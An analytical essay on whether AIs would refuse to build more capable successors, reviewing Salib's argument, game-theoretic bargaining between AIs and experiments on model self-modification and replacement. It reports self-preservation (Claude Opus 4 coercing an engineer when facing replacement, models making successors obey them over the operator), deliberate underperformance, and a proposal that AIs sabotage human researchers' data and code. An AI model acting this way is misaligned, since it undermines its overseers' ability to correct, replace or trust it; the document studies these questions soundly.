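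Clifton also considers agents that lose nothing by fighting, such as a purely spiteful agent that wants its rival to do badly. Clifton thinks such agents are unlikely, but milder spite would also shrink the bargaining range. Training could produce milder spite by selecting agents for how well they do relative to their opponents, since an agent can then benefit from losing a little if its opponent loses more.

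### The race to commit first

Being better able to make commitments doesn't solve Clifton's third problem and may make it worse. Miller and colleagues describe two agents that have to divide $100 and get nothing if they can't agree. An agent that would hate to get less than $80 will probably get $80 from a flexible partner, but two such agents get nothing.

Suppose each agent can either bind itself to demand $80 or stay flexible, and has to decide before it knows what the other has done. Two flexible agents split the money evenly. If an agent thinks there is a probability p that the other will bind itself, it expects

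80 × (1 − p)

from binding itself, and

50 × (1 − p) + 20 × p

from staying flexible. Binding is better if p is less than 0.6. Two agents that each think the chance is even will therefore both bind themselves and get nothing, even though neither has made a mistake in its calculations.

If one agent can commit first to a split that leaves the other $20, and can prove it, the other does best by accepting. Each agent therefore has a reason to commit early, before it knows much about its rival. Being able to read the other's code doesn't remove this incentive, because the agent that waits to read it gets only $20.

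Clifton suggests adding fallback commitments. For example, two agents that have each demanded $80 out of $100 could toss a coin to decide who gets $80 and who gets $20. Each would then get an average of $50 instead of nothing. But the fallbacks must also be compatible, and an agent could commit to one that gives it a 70% chance of winning. Further fallbacks could resolve that clash, as long as the agents eventually reach one on which they agree. Another proposal is to give an AI a surrogate goal, so that it responds to threats of something harmless, such as simulating clouds, exactly as it responds to threats against what its overseer values. If someone carries out a threat against the surrogate goal, little of value is lost.

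### Merging two agents into one

Two agents could also stop being rivals by merging into one agent or adopting the same goal. Miller and colleagues imagine a paper clip maximizer and a thumbtack maximizer that both change their utility functions to value clips and tacks equally. Each does so because it expects the alliance to produce more of what it originally wanted.

But equal weights don't guarantee equal shares. Suppose the merged agent has 100 kilograms of metal, and each kilogram can become either 1,000 clips or 800 tacks. If the weight on clips is w, its utility is

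U = w × clips + (1 − w) × tacks

A kilogram of metal is therefore worth 1,000w as clips and 800(1 − w) as tacks.

| Weight on clips | Value of a kilogram as clips | Value of a kilogram as tacks | What the merged agent makes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.40 | 400 | 480 | 80,000 tacks and no clips |
| 4/9 | 444 | 444 | Any mixture |
| 0.50 | 500 | 400 | 100,000 clips and no tacks |

Each kilogram of metal adds the same utility no matter how much the agent has already used, so the product that is the better use of the first kilogram is the better use of every kilogram. With equal weights, the thumbtack maximizer gets nothing, although it could have made 40,000 tacks from half the metal without merging. The agents can share the metal only if the weight on clips is exactly 4/9, and then every split has the same utility.

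The agents can avoid this by agreeing on a fixed split, such as 50 kilograms for each product. They could also hold a lottery that gives the merged agent an even chance of becoming a pure clip maximizer or a pure tack maximizer. The expected output is the same as with the even split, 50,000 clips and 40,000 tacks. Unlike the coin toss for the mine, this lottery leaves no loser to fight over the result, provided both original agents have really handed over control.

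A weighted sum works better if the metal isn't all alike. Suppose half of it is wire, which makes 1,000 clips or 200 tacks per kilogram, and half is sheet, which makes 200 clips or 800 tacks. For any weight on clips between 1/6 and 4/5, the merged agent turns the wire into clips and the sheet into tacks. A weighted sum can also produce a compromise if the goals have diminishing returns.

A merged agent may not keep its side of the bargain forever. In Miller and colleagues' example, the two allies, which now care equally about paper clips and thumbtacks, meet a powerful third AI that loves thumbtacks and hates paper clips. It threatens war unless they adopt its goal, and they agree because the extra tacks will outweigh the lost clips. After two voluntary changes, the original clip maximizer wants to rid the universe of paper clips. It could have protected itself by refusing in advance any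 later change that was bad for clips, but a partner would worry about any provision that made its own half of the deal easier to undo.

An agent can also cheat by hiding code that will later restore its old goal. Its partner has to look for this code. The agent itself does too, because once its goals have really changed, it doesn't want to change back. As Miller and colleagues point out, an agent gains from changing its goals in this way only if others can at least partly observe the change and the agent cares how they will treat it. An AI far more powerful than its rivals has no such reason to merge.

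### Language models with readable programs and contracts

Researchers have recently begun testing whether language models can use these devices. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) first tested whether models could understand strategic code. They gave the models 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88.0% of the time when class names and comments were hidden, and 84.2% when all the names were scrambled. It made these errors even though predicting how a program will treat an opponent that always cooperates is easier than predicting how it will treat one that is reading its code.

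They then had agents based on the model Kimi-K2 write programs that competed against each other and revise them over ten rounds. Some agents simply maximized their payoff, some did so while avoiding deception and exploitation, and some had instructions to deceive when it was useful. The researchers used the results to model a population in which the more successful types spread. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, populations of cooperative agents and populations of deceptive agents were both stable. In a grid game about collecting coins, the agents that simply maximized their payoff took over.

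The agents' programs relied most on reading their opponents' code in the first round, and much less after that. In the prisoner's dilemma, they settled on simple rules similar to tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move. Tit-for-tat needs repeated play but not readable code, so this cooperation is weak evidence that program equilibrium works in practice. The setup also avoids the hardest problem, because the agents' moves come from short Python programs rather than directly from a neural network.

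Tewolde and colleagues tested six language models in four one-shot dilemmas, and all six defected throughout. They then tried four remedies: repeated play, reputations, contracts and mediators. Contracts and mediators worked best between capable models. A contract here is a payment that depends on what the players do. Suppose a contract in the prisoner's dilemma above makes a defector pay 2 to a partner that cooperates. Defecting against a cooperator then gives 3 − 2 = 1, less than the 2 from cooperating. Cooperating with a defector gives 0 + 2 = 2, more than the 1 from defecting too. A mediator plays for anyone who delegates to it, following a plan that everyone can see.

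In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026), six models negotiated the terms of their own contracts. Two copies of a model each tried to cross a four-by-four board, giving up a chip of the right color for every square. A player scored 20 points for reaching the goal, plus 5 for each chip it had left, and nothing if it failed to reach the goal. On 40 of the 80 boards, one player could finish alone, but the other needed at least one of that player's chips. The stronger player loses 5 points by giving up a chip, but this can raise the weaker player's score from 0 to as much as 75, so there is plenty of room for a deal. The models did poorly on these unequal boards, but Wyse and colleagues found that contracts could improve cooperation beyond what ordinary trading achieved.

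Agents can also sign bad contracts. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026), models that each had private information negotiated contracts in ordinary language. They generally reached deals that benefited both sides when the environment had little or no randomness. In one highly random environment, only three of nine pairings of models did, and a simple rule-based negotiator did better.

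In the contract games by Tewolde and colleagues and by Wyse and colleagues, the experiment's software enforced the terms. Under one type of contract in Wyse and colleagues' game, a player that couldn't hand over a promised chip immediately scored zero. The experiments therefore tested whether models will agree to useful contracts that they can't escape, not whether two AIs could make a contract binding by themselves.

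### Could AIs jointly refuse to self-improve?

Salib's argument depends on AIs solving that harder problem. Even if no AI wanted to build a more capable successor, an arms race could push a group of them to do it. Salib thinks AIs might resist this together better than humans have. They might show each other their plans by exposing their code, or an AI might predict its opponent's plans because the two are exact copies. There might also be only a few AIs capable of self-improvement at first, compared with several dozen human-run labs capable of breakthroughs.

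He bases this on game theory, not on experiments with AIs, and his own paper gives a strong reason to doubt it. He says an AI's learned goals are spread across billions of parameters that nobody can interpret, so the AI can't be sure its successor will share them. Uninterpretable parameters would also make it hard for one AI to check another's intentions. In a footnote, he concedes that understanding the relevant code may be a hard interpretability problem.

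However, an agreement not to self-improve might be easier to check than one about goals. If improvement required large training runs, AIs could watch each other's use of computing power without understanding each other's goals. Salib also suggests that the situation may be a stag hunt, a kind of assurance game. The AIs would then need reassurance more than punishment.

The argument from copies covers fewer cases. Two copies with the same information may well make the same choice, but they can diverge once they have different tasks and experiences, and AIs from different companies aren't copies. Salib himself says coordination could break down as humans build more AIs capable of self-improvement.

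His solution to that problem is for the AIs to stop the humans too, perhaps by corrupting researchers' data, adding bugs to their code or damaging their hardware. The AIs would then have kept the peace among themselves partly by acting together against a third party. Miller and colleagues include a fictional story in which superintelligent AIs similarly form coalitions to fight other coalitions for the universe's resources.

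Reliable agreements could be bad for agents left out of them. Suppose three equally strong AIs are dividing 100 units of resources, and any two can overpower the third. Two of them can agree to take 50 each and leave the third with nothing. The third can then offer one of them 60 to switch sides, and the AI newly left out can make a better offer of its own. No division is stable, because some pair can always do better by excluding the remaining AI. But if two AIs can sign a contract that neither can break, the first pair to sign gets everything, because the third can no longer persuade either of them to switch sides.

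## How does a successor become its creator's rival?

An AI that builds a more capable successor may create a stronger rival than any it already has. Power then shifts in a single step, and Powell expects bargaining to fail when that happens. That is why Salib thinks an AI would want to refuse self-improvement. He calls the original system AI1 and its successor AI2, and considers how AI1 might try to keep AI2 on its side.

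### A new goal, or the same goal in the same words

AI1 makes paper clips and needs more steel, so it builds a more powerful AI2 and gives it the goal of collecting the world's steel. AI2 soon begins taking apart AI1's hardware. AI1 tries to disable AI2, but AI2 can't collect steel if it is disabled, so it destroys AI1.

AI1's mistake was to give AI2 one of its instrumental goals as a final goal. AI1 wanted steel only for making clips, but AI2 wants steel for its own sake and has no reason to give any up. If AI1 simply wanted there to be a lot of clips, it could have avoided the conflict by giving AI2 that goal and letting it work out that making clips requires steel.

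AI1 could instead copy its own goal into AI2. This seems easier for AI1 than for human developers, because human goals are complicated and hard to write down, while AI1's objective function, the rule that scored it in training, is already code. But if this function rewards an AI only for its own clips, AI2 does best by taking AI1's steel, and AI1 has built a direct competitor that is better at making clips.

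If AI1 cares only about its own output, it can avoid this rivalry by giving AI2 the goal of maximizing the clips that AI1 makes, with "AI1" always meaning the original. AI2 would then bring AI1 steel and protect it, because only AI1's clips would count toward AI2's goal. If every clip in the world counted instead, AI2 would still take the steel if it could make more clips from it than AI1 could.

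### The same rewards, different lessons

AI1 might also avoid having two separate scores. A single objective function, running on one machine and storing its result in one place, could score both AIs together. Or AI1 could retrain itself on new data until it becomes AI2, with the same function scoring it before and after. Under either arrangement, AI2 can't score well while AI1 scores badly.

Salib argues that this wouldn't make AI2 safe for AI1, because a trained system may not value what its objective function measures. Goal misgeneralization could lead AI1 to value bending metal, which earned it rewards throughout training, instead of making clips. AI2, trained on the same function, might find that casting makes clips faster and learn to value casting. If AI2 casts 100,000 clips in the time AI1 takes to bend 50,000, the shared function scores AI2's work twice as high. But AI1 would see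 those 100,000 clips as wasted metal, so it has a reason to keep metal away from AI2. AI2, expecting this, has a reason to attack first.

Salib compares AI1 with humans. Natural selection favored people who passed on more of their genes, but people came to value food and sex, and they kept valuing them after Darwin explained natural selection. Few people would give up the goal of not starving to make their descendants 20% more fertile on average.

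He gives three reasons to expect something similar in highly capable AIs:

- Many other goals go along with the intended one during training. A system will probably earn its first rewards by pursuing one of these, and further training then builds on it.
- Concrete goals are easier to plan around than abstract ones. It is easier to decide what to do in the morning by thinking about food than by thinking about descendants.
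- Developers discard systems that show signs of pursuing the reward itself, for example by tampering with the scoring.

These are reasons to think that neither AI will value exactly what the objective function measures. Salib's argument also requires that the two AIs' goals differ from each other, and similar training might give both the same mistaken goal of bending. He expects their goals to differ because the point of building AI2 is to find better strategies than AI1's. But AI1 could try to build an AI2 that was simply faster at bending. And even if AI2 did learn a different goal, such as molding clips from plastic, it might have little use for AI1's metal.

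To rule out the rivalry, AI1 would have to find out what both systems actually value. Human developers can't yet do this reliably for the AIs they build, and Salib sees no reason why it would be much easier for AI1.

Retraining avoids having two AIs at once, but it could still erase AI1's goal. Salib posted a shorter version of the paper on the Alignment Forum, where one reader suggested that an AI could change itself in small steps, check each one and keep backups. Salib replied that a successor with different goals wouldn't want to restore the original. That is a good reason not to let the changed system decide whether to restore it. But an unchanged copy of AI1 could make that decision, at least until the new version became capable enough to take that power away.

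### Exact copies and faster hardware

Instead of training a successor, AI1 could run millions of exact copies of itself. Salib objects that large groups can behave in ways that don't match their members' goals, as companies and governments do. He also argues that if AI1's goal is to maximize the metal that AI1 bends, a copy with the same goal is a competitor. But that is true only if each copy takes "AI1" to mean itself, because copies that took it to mean the original would help the original bend metal.

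Another reader of the forum post suggested deleting the copies after a short time, or once they finished a task, and not letting them make further copies. This would limit how far their goals could drift from AI1's. But it wouldn't help with copies that are rivals from the start, because a copy that values only its own bending has a reason to resist deletion and is as capable as the AI trying to delete it.

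AI1 could also run its existing code on faster hardware. Salib considers this a relatively low-risk kind of self-improvement, but argues that speed alone might change an AI's priorities. He compares it to a simulated human brain running at very high speed, which would find it hard to deal with objects in a slow world and would have very different uses for its time. However, if AI1 thought a thousand times faster, it might change how it bends metal without changing its final goal of bending it. This is the weakest of Salib's cases because it involves no second AI and no new training. He adds that AI1 might have to build a semiconductor factory, which would give people a better chance of noticing, but it could probably speed up a lot by renting existing chips.

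Other readers listed more improvements of this kind, such as better world models and narrow AIs used as tools. Salib agreed that some improvements carry less risk, but thought these were less likely to transform an AI's capabilities.

### Are self-referential goals the default?

Salib expects self-referential goals like AI1's to be the default because training rewards a system for what it does itself, but a lone clip maker would earn the same rewards with a world-state goal. Training can separate the two goals if there are other clip makers. Suppose AI1 trains alongside a more efficient AI and is rewarded only for its own clips. Giving its steel away would increase the total number of clips but reduce AI1's reward, so training would push it toward a self-referential goal. If the two AIs were instead rewarded for their total output, giving the steel away would increase AI1's reward, and training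 would push it toward a world-state goal. AI1 can learn in either setup because its actions affect its reward in both, so the default depends on which other AIs are in the training environment and how developers divide the credit.

Today's language models fit Salib's description less well than a clip maker would. They learn most of what they know by predicting words in human writing, and developers then reward them for responses that meet people's expectations. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) describes the result as acquired preferences, not inherent values, because these systems have no inner drive to maintain themselves. The reward depends on the model's own response, as Salib says it must, but it usually covers a single response or task. It doesn't obviously favor a model that wants to write as many good answers as it can over one that wants the user to have a good answer.

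It also isn't clear what "I" refers to when a language model uses it. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, told five open-weight models about a second deployment identical to their own and asked whether it was them. Fewer than 1% of the answers were yes. They then trained separate versions of each model to take "I" to mean its weights (the numbers that training adjusts), its goal, its preferences, its family of models or the process currently running. Each version learned from 1,200 short dialogues that contained no desires, intentions or value judgments. Models trained to identify with their goal then said the identical deployment was them 80% of the time, while those trained to identify with the running process never did.

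If AI1 counts every system with its goal as itself, "the clips I make" includes the clips its copies make, and the copies have no reason to compete. The models' original answers are closer to what Salib's argument requires, because the models treated an identical deployment as somebody else. But a model's answers about identity are weak evidence of whether it would compete with a copy for steel.

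### Gans's power-seeking helper

Salib knows of only one earlier academic paper that formally examines whether AIs would have an incentive to improve themselves, *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (Gans 2017). In its model, a paper clip AI lives in a "jungle" economy, where agents can take everything from weaker ones without using up resources, and nobody can form alliances. Gans published the model in *AI & Society* in 2026.

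In this economy, an AI uses up resources to become stronger, but not to take resources from others. Suppose people hold 100 units of resources, spread evenly from the weakest person, with a strength of 0, to the strongest, with a strength of 1. An AI with strength s can take 100s units. If reaching that strength uses 40s² units, each increase in strength brings in more than it uses, so the AI becomes stronger than everybody, takes all 100 units and has 60 left. If reaching it uses 100s² units, the AI does best by stopping at a strength of 0.5, where it takes 50 units and has 25 left.

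So far, the AI has gained strength by itself. Gans then assumes that an AI can improve itself only by using other AIs with specialized goals, and that it can gain power only by using one that specializes in gaining power. Suppose a clip maker with no power switches on such an AI. The new AI uses every resource it can get, including the clip maker's own, to gain more power, so the clip maker makes no clips. The clip maker therefore does better by never switching the new AI on.

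The clip maker will still build research AIs, because they have no power and it can withhold resources from them. The research AIs have the same reason as the clip maker not to switch on a power-seeking AI. Gans concludes that all these AIs will stay weak and get resources only through voluntary trade, so people can safely switch on the clip maker.

The power-seeking AI resembles Salib's steel collector because its creator would give it the creator's own instrumental goal as a final goal. Gans considers designing it to hand over everything it acquires, but argues that it could never be certain its job was finished, so it would keep itself running and might go on gathering power with resources that the clip maker wanted. He acknowledges that his result fails if an AI can improve itself without creating a separate agent and stay committed to its original goals, but his paper doesn't settle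 whether an AI could do this.

Gans and Salib disagree about successors that do research. Gans's clip maker has good reason to build them, whereas Salib's AI1 has reason to fear any successor more capable than itself. Gans's conclusion holds only if research ability brings no power, which is hard to believe of an AI that can invent better AIs. Salib also says his argument doesn't rely on Gans's contestable assumptions, such as the assumption that an AI can improve itself only by creating narrower, specialized systems.

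Even if Gans is right that a paperclip-making AI would restrain itself, that restraint would not protect anyone from an AI whose original goal is power. In VoxEU's *AI and the paperclip problem*, he says the greater risk is that a person gives an AI the goal of acquiring power and it succeeds.

### Six orderings and a predicted pause

According to Salib, whether an AI would refuse to improve itself depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: improving itself, seeing the risk in doing so, and aligning a successor with its own goals.

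| Order in which the abilities arrive | What the AI does | Salib's initial danger rating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Improve, see the risk, align | Improves itself until it sees the risk, then pauses to solve alignment | Moderate |
| 2. Improve, align, see the risk | Improves itself without pausing | High |
| 3. See the risk, improve, align | Waits until it has solved alignment | Low |
| 4. See the risk, align, improve | Waits until it can do both | Low |
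| 5. Align, see the risk, improve | Improves itself as soon as it can | High |
| 6. Align, improve, see the risk | Improves itself as soon as it can | High |

He thinks the third order is by far the most likely, because he expects AIs to solve easier problems first. Most people can understand why a powerful AI might be dangerous, only a few can improve on the best AI, and nobody has solved alignment.

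He also argues that the harder problems include the easier ones. To improve itself deliberately, an AI needs to know that it has goals and that a more capable system might pursue them in unexpected ways, and this knowledge is most of what it needs to see the risk. Building a capable AI that shares your goals is also only one way of building a capable AI, and probably a rare one.

He is less worried than the table suggests about the orders he initially rates as highly dangerous. In the fifth and sixth, AIs learn to align a successor before they can improve themselves. That would be likely only if alignment were easier than improving AI. In that case, people would probably solve alignment soon too, since they can already improve AI.

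Salib predicts from the third order that progress will plateau for a time, "at least if the AIs have any say", once AIs reach roughly human-level ability, meaning they can do any cognitive task about as well as an average person. An AI at that level would see the risk in a successor but couldn't yet remove it, so it would wait. That would give people a fair chance of solving alignment first.

### Would seeing the risk be enough?

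People also see the risk, yet they keep building more capable AIs. Salib thinks an arms race may be the reason, but an AI could have a reason to build a more capable successor even without an arms race.

Suppose AI1 wants as many clips as possible and would make 10 million without a successor. If it builds AI2, there will be 100 million clips if AI2 shares its goal and none otherwise. Building AI2 is then the better bet as long as AI1 thinks AI2 has more than a 10% chance of sharing its goal. So Salib needs to show more than that alignment is hard. An agent that would risk its resources for a large enough prize would also risk building a successor, unless the odds were very bad or it could improve them by waiting.

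Waiting is what Salib expects, and without rivals he may well be right. Say that AI2 has a 30% chance of sharing AI1's goal if AI1 builds it now, and a 90% chance if AI1 works on alignment for ten years first. The expected number of clips is 30 million if it builds now and 90 million if it waits. But AI1 may not survive the wait. If r is the probability that a rival takes its steel or its developers turn it off in the meantime, then waiting is worth

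90 × (1 − r) million clips

AI1 does better by building immediately if r is more than two thirds.

That situation may not be unusual for an AI. Salib notes that when people develop better models, they are likely to stop running the old ones. He treats this as a reason for AIs to hold back human research, but it could just as well lead an AI to risk creating a successor before it is shut down.

*Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) describes a debate about a similar choice at an AI safety event in October 2026. In recursive self-improvement, an AI creates a better AI, which in turn creates a better one. One view at the event was that everybody would be better off if nobody started this process, but each company or country would be better off starting it than holding back. Some attendees rejected this description. Conitzer's working group tried to list conditions for going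 ahead and came up with a great many, partly because its members were imagining very different outcomes. People can recognize a risk without knowing how large it is or what to do about it, and the same might be true of an AI.

An AI might also find alignment easier than people do. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* gives two reasons why people struggle to pass on their values to an AI: the values are complex, and people aren't aware enough of them to explain them. An AI that valued only bent metal would avoid the first problem. It could still face the second if it wasn't sure whether it valued bent metal, the act of bending, or the sensor readings that usually accompanied both.

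AI1 would have another advantage, because it could do the alignment research itself. Conitzer argues that people can't fully automate alignment research, because they would still have to create the AI that does it. He doubts they could do this final piece of alignment work well. AI1 already has the goals it wants to pass on, so it doesn't face this problem when it builds AI2. However, AI2 would then have to pass those goals on to AI3. If each AI has a 95% chance of passing on its goals intact, the original goals have only about a 36% chance of surviving 20 generations.

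*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) similarly argues that if a new version of a system chooses its own successors, guarantees about the old version need checking again. Researchers have proved some results about when idealized agents preserve their goals, but it is still an open question whether systems based on language models would do so over long series of updates.

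### AI research in 2026

Salib's prediction has had an early but imperfect test. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* reports that Anthropic published data in June 2026 suggesting that its models had sped up coding, debugging and research. Anthropic's Jack Clark told Axios that the company saw signs of AI progress speeding up in the coming years, which is the opposite of a plateau. In December 2025, OpenAI had also described recursive self-improvement as potentially dangerous if researchers don't share information about it.

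Hao and Ho describe models that increasingly help to build their own successors by generating training data, evaluating saved versions and steering training runs. By November 2026, Conitzer could name four young companies working on recursive self-improvement. As an ordinary user, he asked an AI to train the largest language model it could from scratch. The AI did so without further help, and when he asked it to improve the result, it tried many kinds of changes with some success. The new model was far less capable than the AI that built it, so it posed no threat to that AI.

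None of this refutes Salib. He predicted a pause only if AIs have a say, and in these examples people decide what to build and the AIs do what they are told. It is also debatable whether the systems involved can match an average person at every cognitive task. Salib also explicitly excludes tool-like AIs that people use to improve AI but that have no model of their own goals. He calls these a serious danger but doesn't count what they do as self-improvement.

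However, these conditions make the prediction a much weaker reason to lower estimates of AI risk than Salib suggests, because people can use AIs to build more capable successors without any of those AIs wanting one. The examples also weaken his argument about the order of the three abilities. He says an AI with no awareness of its goals wouldn't know what to improve about itself, but a developer can tell it which score to raise.

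If Salib were right about what AIs want, capable models might show reluctance when doing this work. Anthropic looked for something like this in Claude Opus 4. In its May 2025 system card (a report on a model's testing), Anthropic says that the model sometimes acted to preserve itself in extreme scenarios, but that this didn't seem to affect its behavior in more ordinary settings, such as AI safety research. Staff also read a sample of transcripts from tests of dangerous capabilities, including AI research, and found no sign that the model was deliberately underperforming to hide its abilities.

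This is some evidence against reluctance in one older model. But the same card reports that the model's written reasoning often left out information that influenced its behavior, so reading transcripts might not be enough to detect reluctance. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, also found that an early version of the model could deliberately underperform if it learned that doing well would get it removed from service.

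A few experiments let models decide when to stop improving. Stroganov (2026), in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, gave six models tools to rewrite their own system prompts, the standing instructions a model reads before a conversation. Each model drafted a new prompt, tested it in conversations, and then either adopted it or declared itself finished. In some runs the model's task was to make itself better, in others to make itself happier, and in others it had no assigned goal.

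Whether a model chose to stop depended more on the model than on the task. Both Claude models stopped in every run, while GPT-4o stopped in only 11% of its runs. Stroganov extended one GPT-4o run by hand, and it reached 101 rounds of changes.

Some of these models did refuse further self-improvement, but not for Salib's reason. Claude Opus 4.5 usually stopped within three rounds, saying that more changes without evidence of a problem would be "dishonest". The models had little reason to see the next version as a rival, because they were changing only their instructions, not their weights, and the honesty, clarity and curiosity they wrote into their prompts remained stable even over 100 rounds.

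### Models facing replacement

Researchers have tested more directly whether a model will resist a successor, and whether its resistance depends on whether the successor shares its goals. In one group of Anthropic's scenarios, Claude Opus 4 worked as an assistant at a fictional company. It had access to emails that implied it would soon be replaced and contained information it could use to coerce the engineer in charge. It was instructed to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals.

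Even when the emails stated that the replacement was more capable and shared its values, the model tried to coerce the engineer in 84% of runs. The rate was higher when the emails implied that the replacement had different values.

The model therefore had more reason to resist a replacement with different values, consistent with Salib's argument. But most of the resistance remained even when the replacement shared its values. In a footnote, Salib suggests that an AI might gladly accept a more powerful replacement that was perfectly aligned with its highest priorities, but Claude Opus 4 mostly didn't. It may not have believed the emails. Or it may have had something like a self-referential goal. If it valued being helpful itself, a replacement that valued its own helpfulness would not fulfill that goal.

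Anthropic designed the test so that the model could only coerce the engineer or accept replacement. When the model had other options, it strongly preferred ethical ones, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers. The 84% is therefore the rate in one constructed dilemma, not an estimate of how often the model would resist replacement in ordinary use.

Hao and Ho varied both the replacement and what the model took itself to be. In their scenarios, a maintainer proposes to shut down the model, delete its weights and give its work to another deployment. The replacement either has the same weights, context, goal and preferences, or differs in every respect but is equally good at the job. In a separate scenario, they ask the model how to configure a successor much more capable than itself.

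| What the model has learned that "I" means | Accepts an identical replacement | Accepts an unrelated replacement | Has its successor follow the operator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No added training | 47% | 58% | 96% |
| Its weights | 74% | 18% | 85% |
| Its family of models | 74% | 28% | 43% |
| Its goal | 95% | 52% | 46% |
| Its preferences | 84% | 13% | 41% |
| The running process | 11% | 5% | 86% |

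Without the added training, the models were slightly less willing to accept an identical replacement, which would share their goal, than an unrelated one. Models that identified with their goal or their preferences were much more willing to accept the identical one. Models that identified with the running process mostly rejected both, since that process would end either way. Similarly, a clip maker that counts only its own clips wouldn't count those made by a replacement with the same goal.

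In the successor scenario, a model could train the successor to follow the operator, to continue the model itself, or to obey the model and its backup over the operator. Models trained to identify with their family, goal or preferences chose to continue themselves 43% to 48% of the time, compared with 4% for models without that training. In another 8% to 17% of cases, they chose to have the successor obey them over the operator.

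The models chose between labeled options in a single message, with no tools and no real successor to configure. They also could not refuse to build the successor, because the scenario said they had already developed it. Within those limits, models that cared about continuing responded to the danger of a successor by choosing to make it like themselves. AI1 has the same strategy, but it would have to make the strategy succeed, while these models only had to select it.

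## What changes when the agents' goals are tied together?

An AI that makes its successor like itself is trying to tie the successor's goal to its own. Two agents can be tied in several ways:

- They can share a world-state goal, such as having as many paper clips as possible in existence.
- Each can give some weight to the other's payoff alongside its own, like a steel collector that also values paper clips a little.
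- Each can need the other, even though their goals have nothing in common. For example, only the collector can refine ore, and only the clip maker can generate electricity.

Mutual dependence changes how agents act but not their final goals. Suppose the clip maker and the collector split 100 tons of steel a year evenly, and the clip maker would get only 30 tons without the collector. The clip maker would lose 20 tons a year by removing the collector, so it leaves the collector running. But it would still rather have 70 tons than 50, so it has a reason to take as much as it can without stopping the collector from working. If it later learns to refine ore and can get 60 tons by itself, it no longer has any reason to keep the collector. The two agents may still be independent in Salib's sense, because the clip maker needs the collector to keep working but doesn't need it to achieve its goal.

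A shared goal or real concern for the other agent should last longer, since neither disappears when an agent learns a new skill. However, if the concern is only partial, a lot of conflict can remain.

### Concern in a prisoner's dilemma

Suppose two agents get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Each agent maximizes

(1 − s) × its own payoff + s × the other's payoff

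An agent with s = 0 cares only about itself. If both agents have s = 0.5, they share the goal of maximizing the total.

If an agent defects against a cooperator, it gains 2 and the other agent loses 3. It defects if 2(1 − s) is greater than 3s, which means s is below 0.4. If it defects against a defector, it gains 1 and the other loses 4, so it defects only if s is below 0.2. Agents with s below 0.2 always defect, and agents with s above 0.4 always cooperate.

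Between 0.2 and 0.4, each agent does best by doing the opposite of what the other does. With s = 0.3, an agent values the outcomes like this:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It cooperates | 3 | 1.5 |
| It defects | 3.5 | 1 |

The game is now Chicken rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In one equilibrium the first agent gets 5 and the second gets 0, and in another the payoffs are reversed. The agent with 0 doesn't retaliate, because doing so would gain it 1 but reduce the other's payoff by 4, and it cares enough about the other agent for that loss to outweigh its own gain. Some concern for each other has raised the total payoff from 2 to 5, but one agent gets all of it. Each would prefer to be that agent, so each has a reason to commit to defecting before the other does.

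The agents may also fail to settle which of them gives way. In a third equilibrium, each cooperates at random with probability 5s − 1. At s = 0.3 that probability is one half, so both agents defect a quarter of the time.

### Concern in contests and negotiations

In the contest over 100 units, agents that cared only about themselves spent 25 units each. Now give each agent a weight of s on the other's payoff. If an agent spends x and the other spends y, an extra unit of spending shifts about 100y/(x + y)² units from the other agent to itself. Each unit it wins is worth 1 − s to it, but it also minds the other's loss by s, so the net value is 1 − 2s. The unit it spends costs it 1 − s. It stops increasing its spending when

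(1 − 2s) × 100y/(x + y)² = 1 − s

Since the agents are alike, x = y, and each spends

x = 100(1 − 2s) / (4(1 − s))

| Weight on the other's payoff | Each agent spends | Each agent nets on average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 25 | 25 |
| 0.1 | 22.2 | 27.8 |
| 0.25 | 16.7 | 33.3 |
| 0.4 | 8.3 | 41.7 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 50 |

In this contest, the agents waste less as they care more about each other, but they stop fighting only when each cares about the other as much as itself. A weight just above 0.4 on the other's payoff would end the prisoner's dilemma, but here each agent would still spend about 8 units trying to beat the other.

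If only the clip maker cares, with a weight of 0.25, it spends 16 units and the collector spends 24. The clip maker then nets 24 on average and the collector nets 36. They waste less than before, but the collector gets all the benefit, and the clip maker nets slightly less than the 25 it would have netted without caring.

Concern helps more when the agents can negotiate. Suppose each expects 40 units from a fight that would waste 20 of the 100 in dispute. A selfish agent will accept no less than 40. If each agent instead gives the other's share a weight of 0.25 and its own a weight of 0.75, it will accept as little as 30, because 0.75 × 30 + 0.25 × 70 = 40, which is also the value it places on fighting. The range of divisions that both agents would accept widens from 20 units to 40.

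Tying the agents' goals together can also prevent an attack on a rising rival. In the earlier example, an older agent expected 130 units from attacking a newer one and at most 120 from keeping the peace, while the newer agent expected 50 from the fight and 80 from peace. If the older agent gives the newer one's payoff a weight of 0.3, attacking is worth 0.7 × 130 + 0.3 × 50 = 106 and peace is worth 0.7 × 120 + 0.3 × 80 = 108. The older agent keeps the peace at any weight above 0.25. If both agents give each other's payoff the same weight, a weight above one sixth is enough, because the newer agent then settles for less in the second period.

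### The part of the conflict that concern can't remove

*Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai, 2011) splits two-player games into a cooperative part and a competitive part. In the cooperative part, both players get the average of their two payoffs. In the competitive part, one player gets half the difference between the payoffs and the other loses the same amount. For the lone defector and its victim, with payoffs of 5 and 0, the cooperative part gives each player 2.5, and the competitive part gives the defector +2.5 and the victim −2.5.

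If C is the shared part and D is the opposed part for one agent, that agent's payoff is C + D and the other's is C − D. Putting a weight of s on the other's payoff gives

(1 − s)(C + D) + s(C − D) = C + (1 − 2s)D

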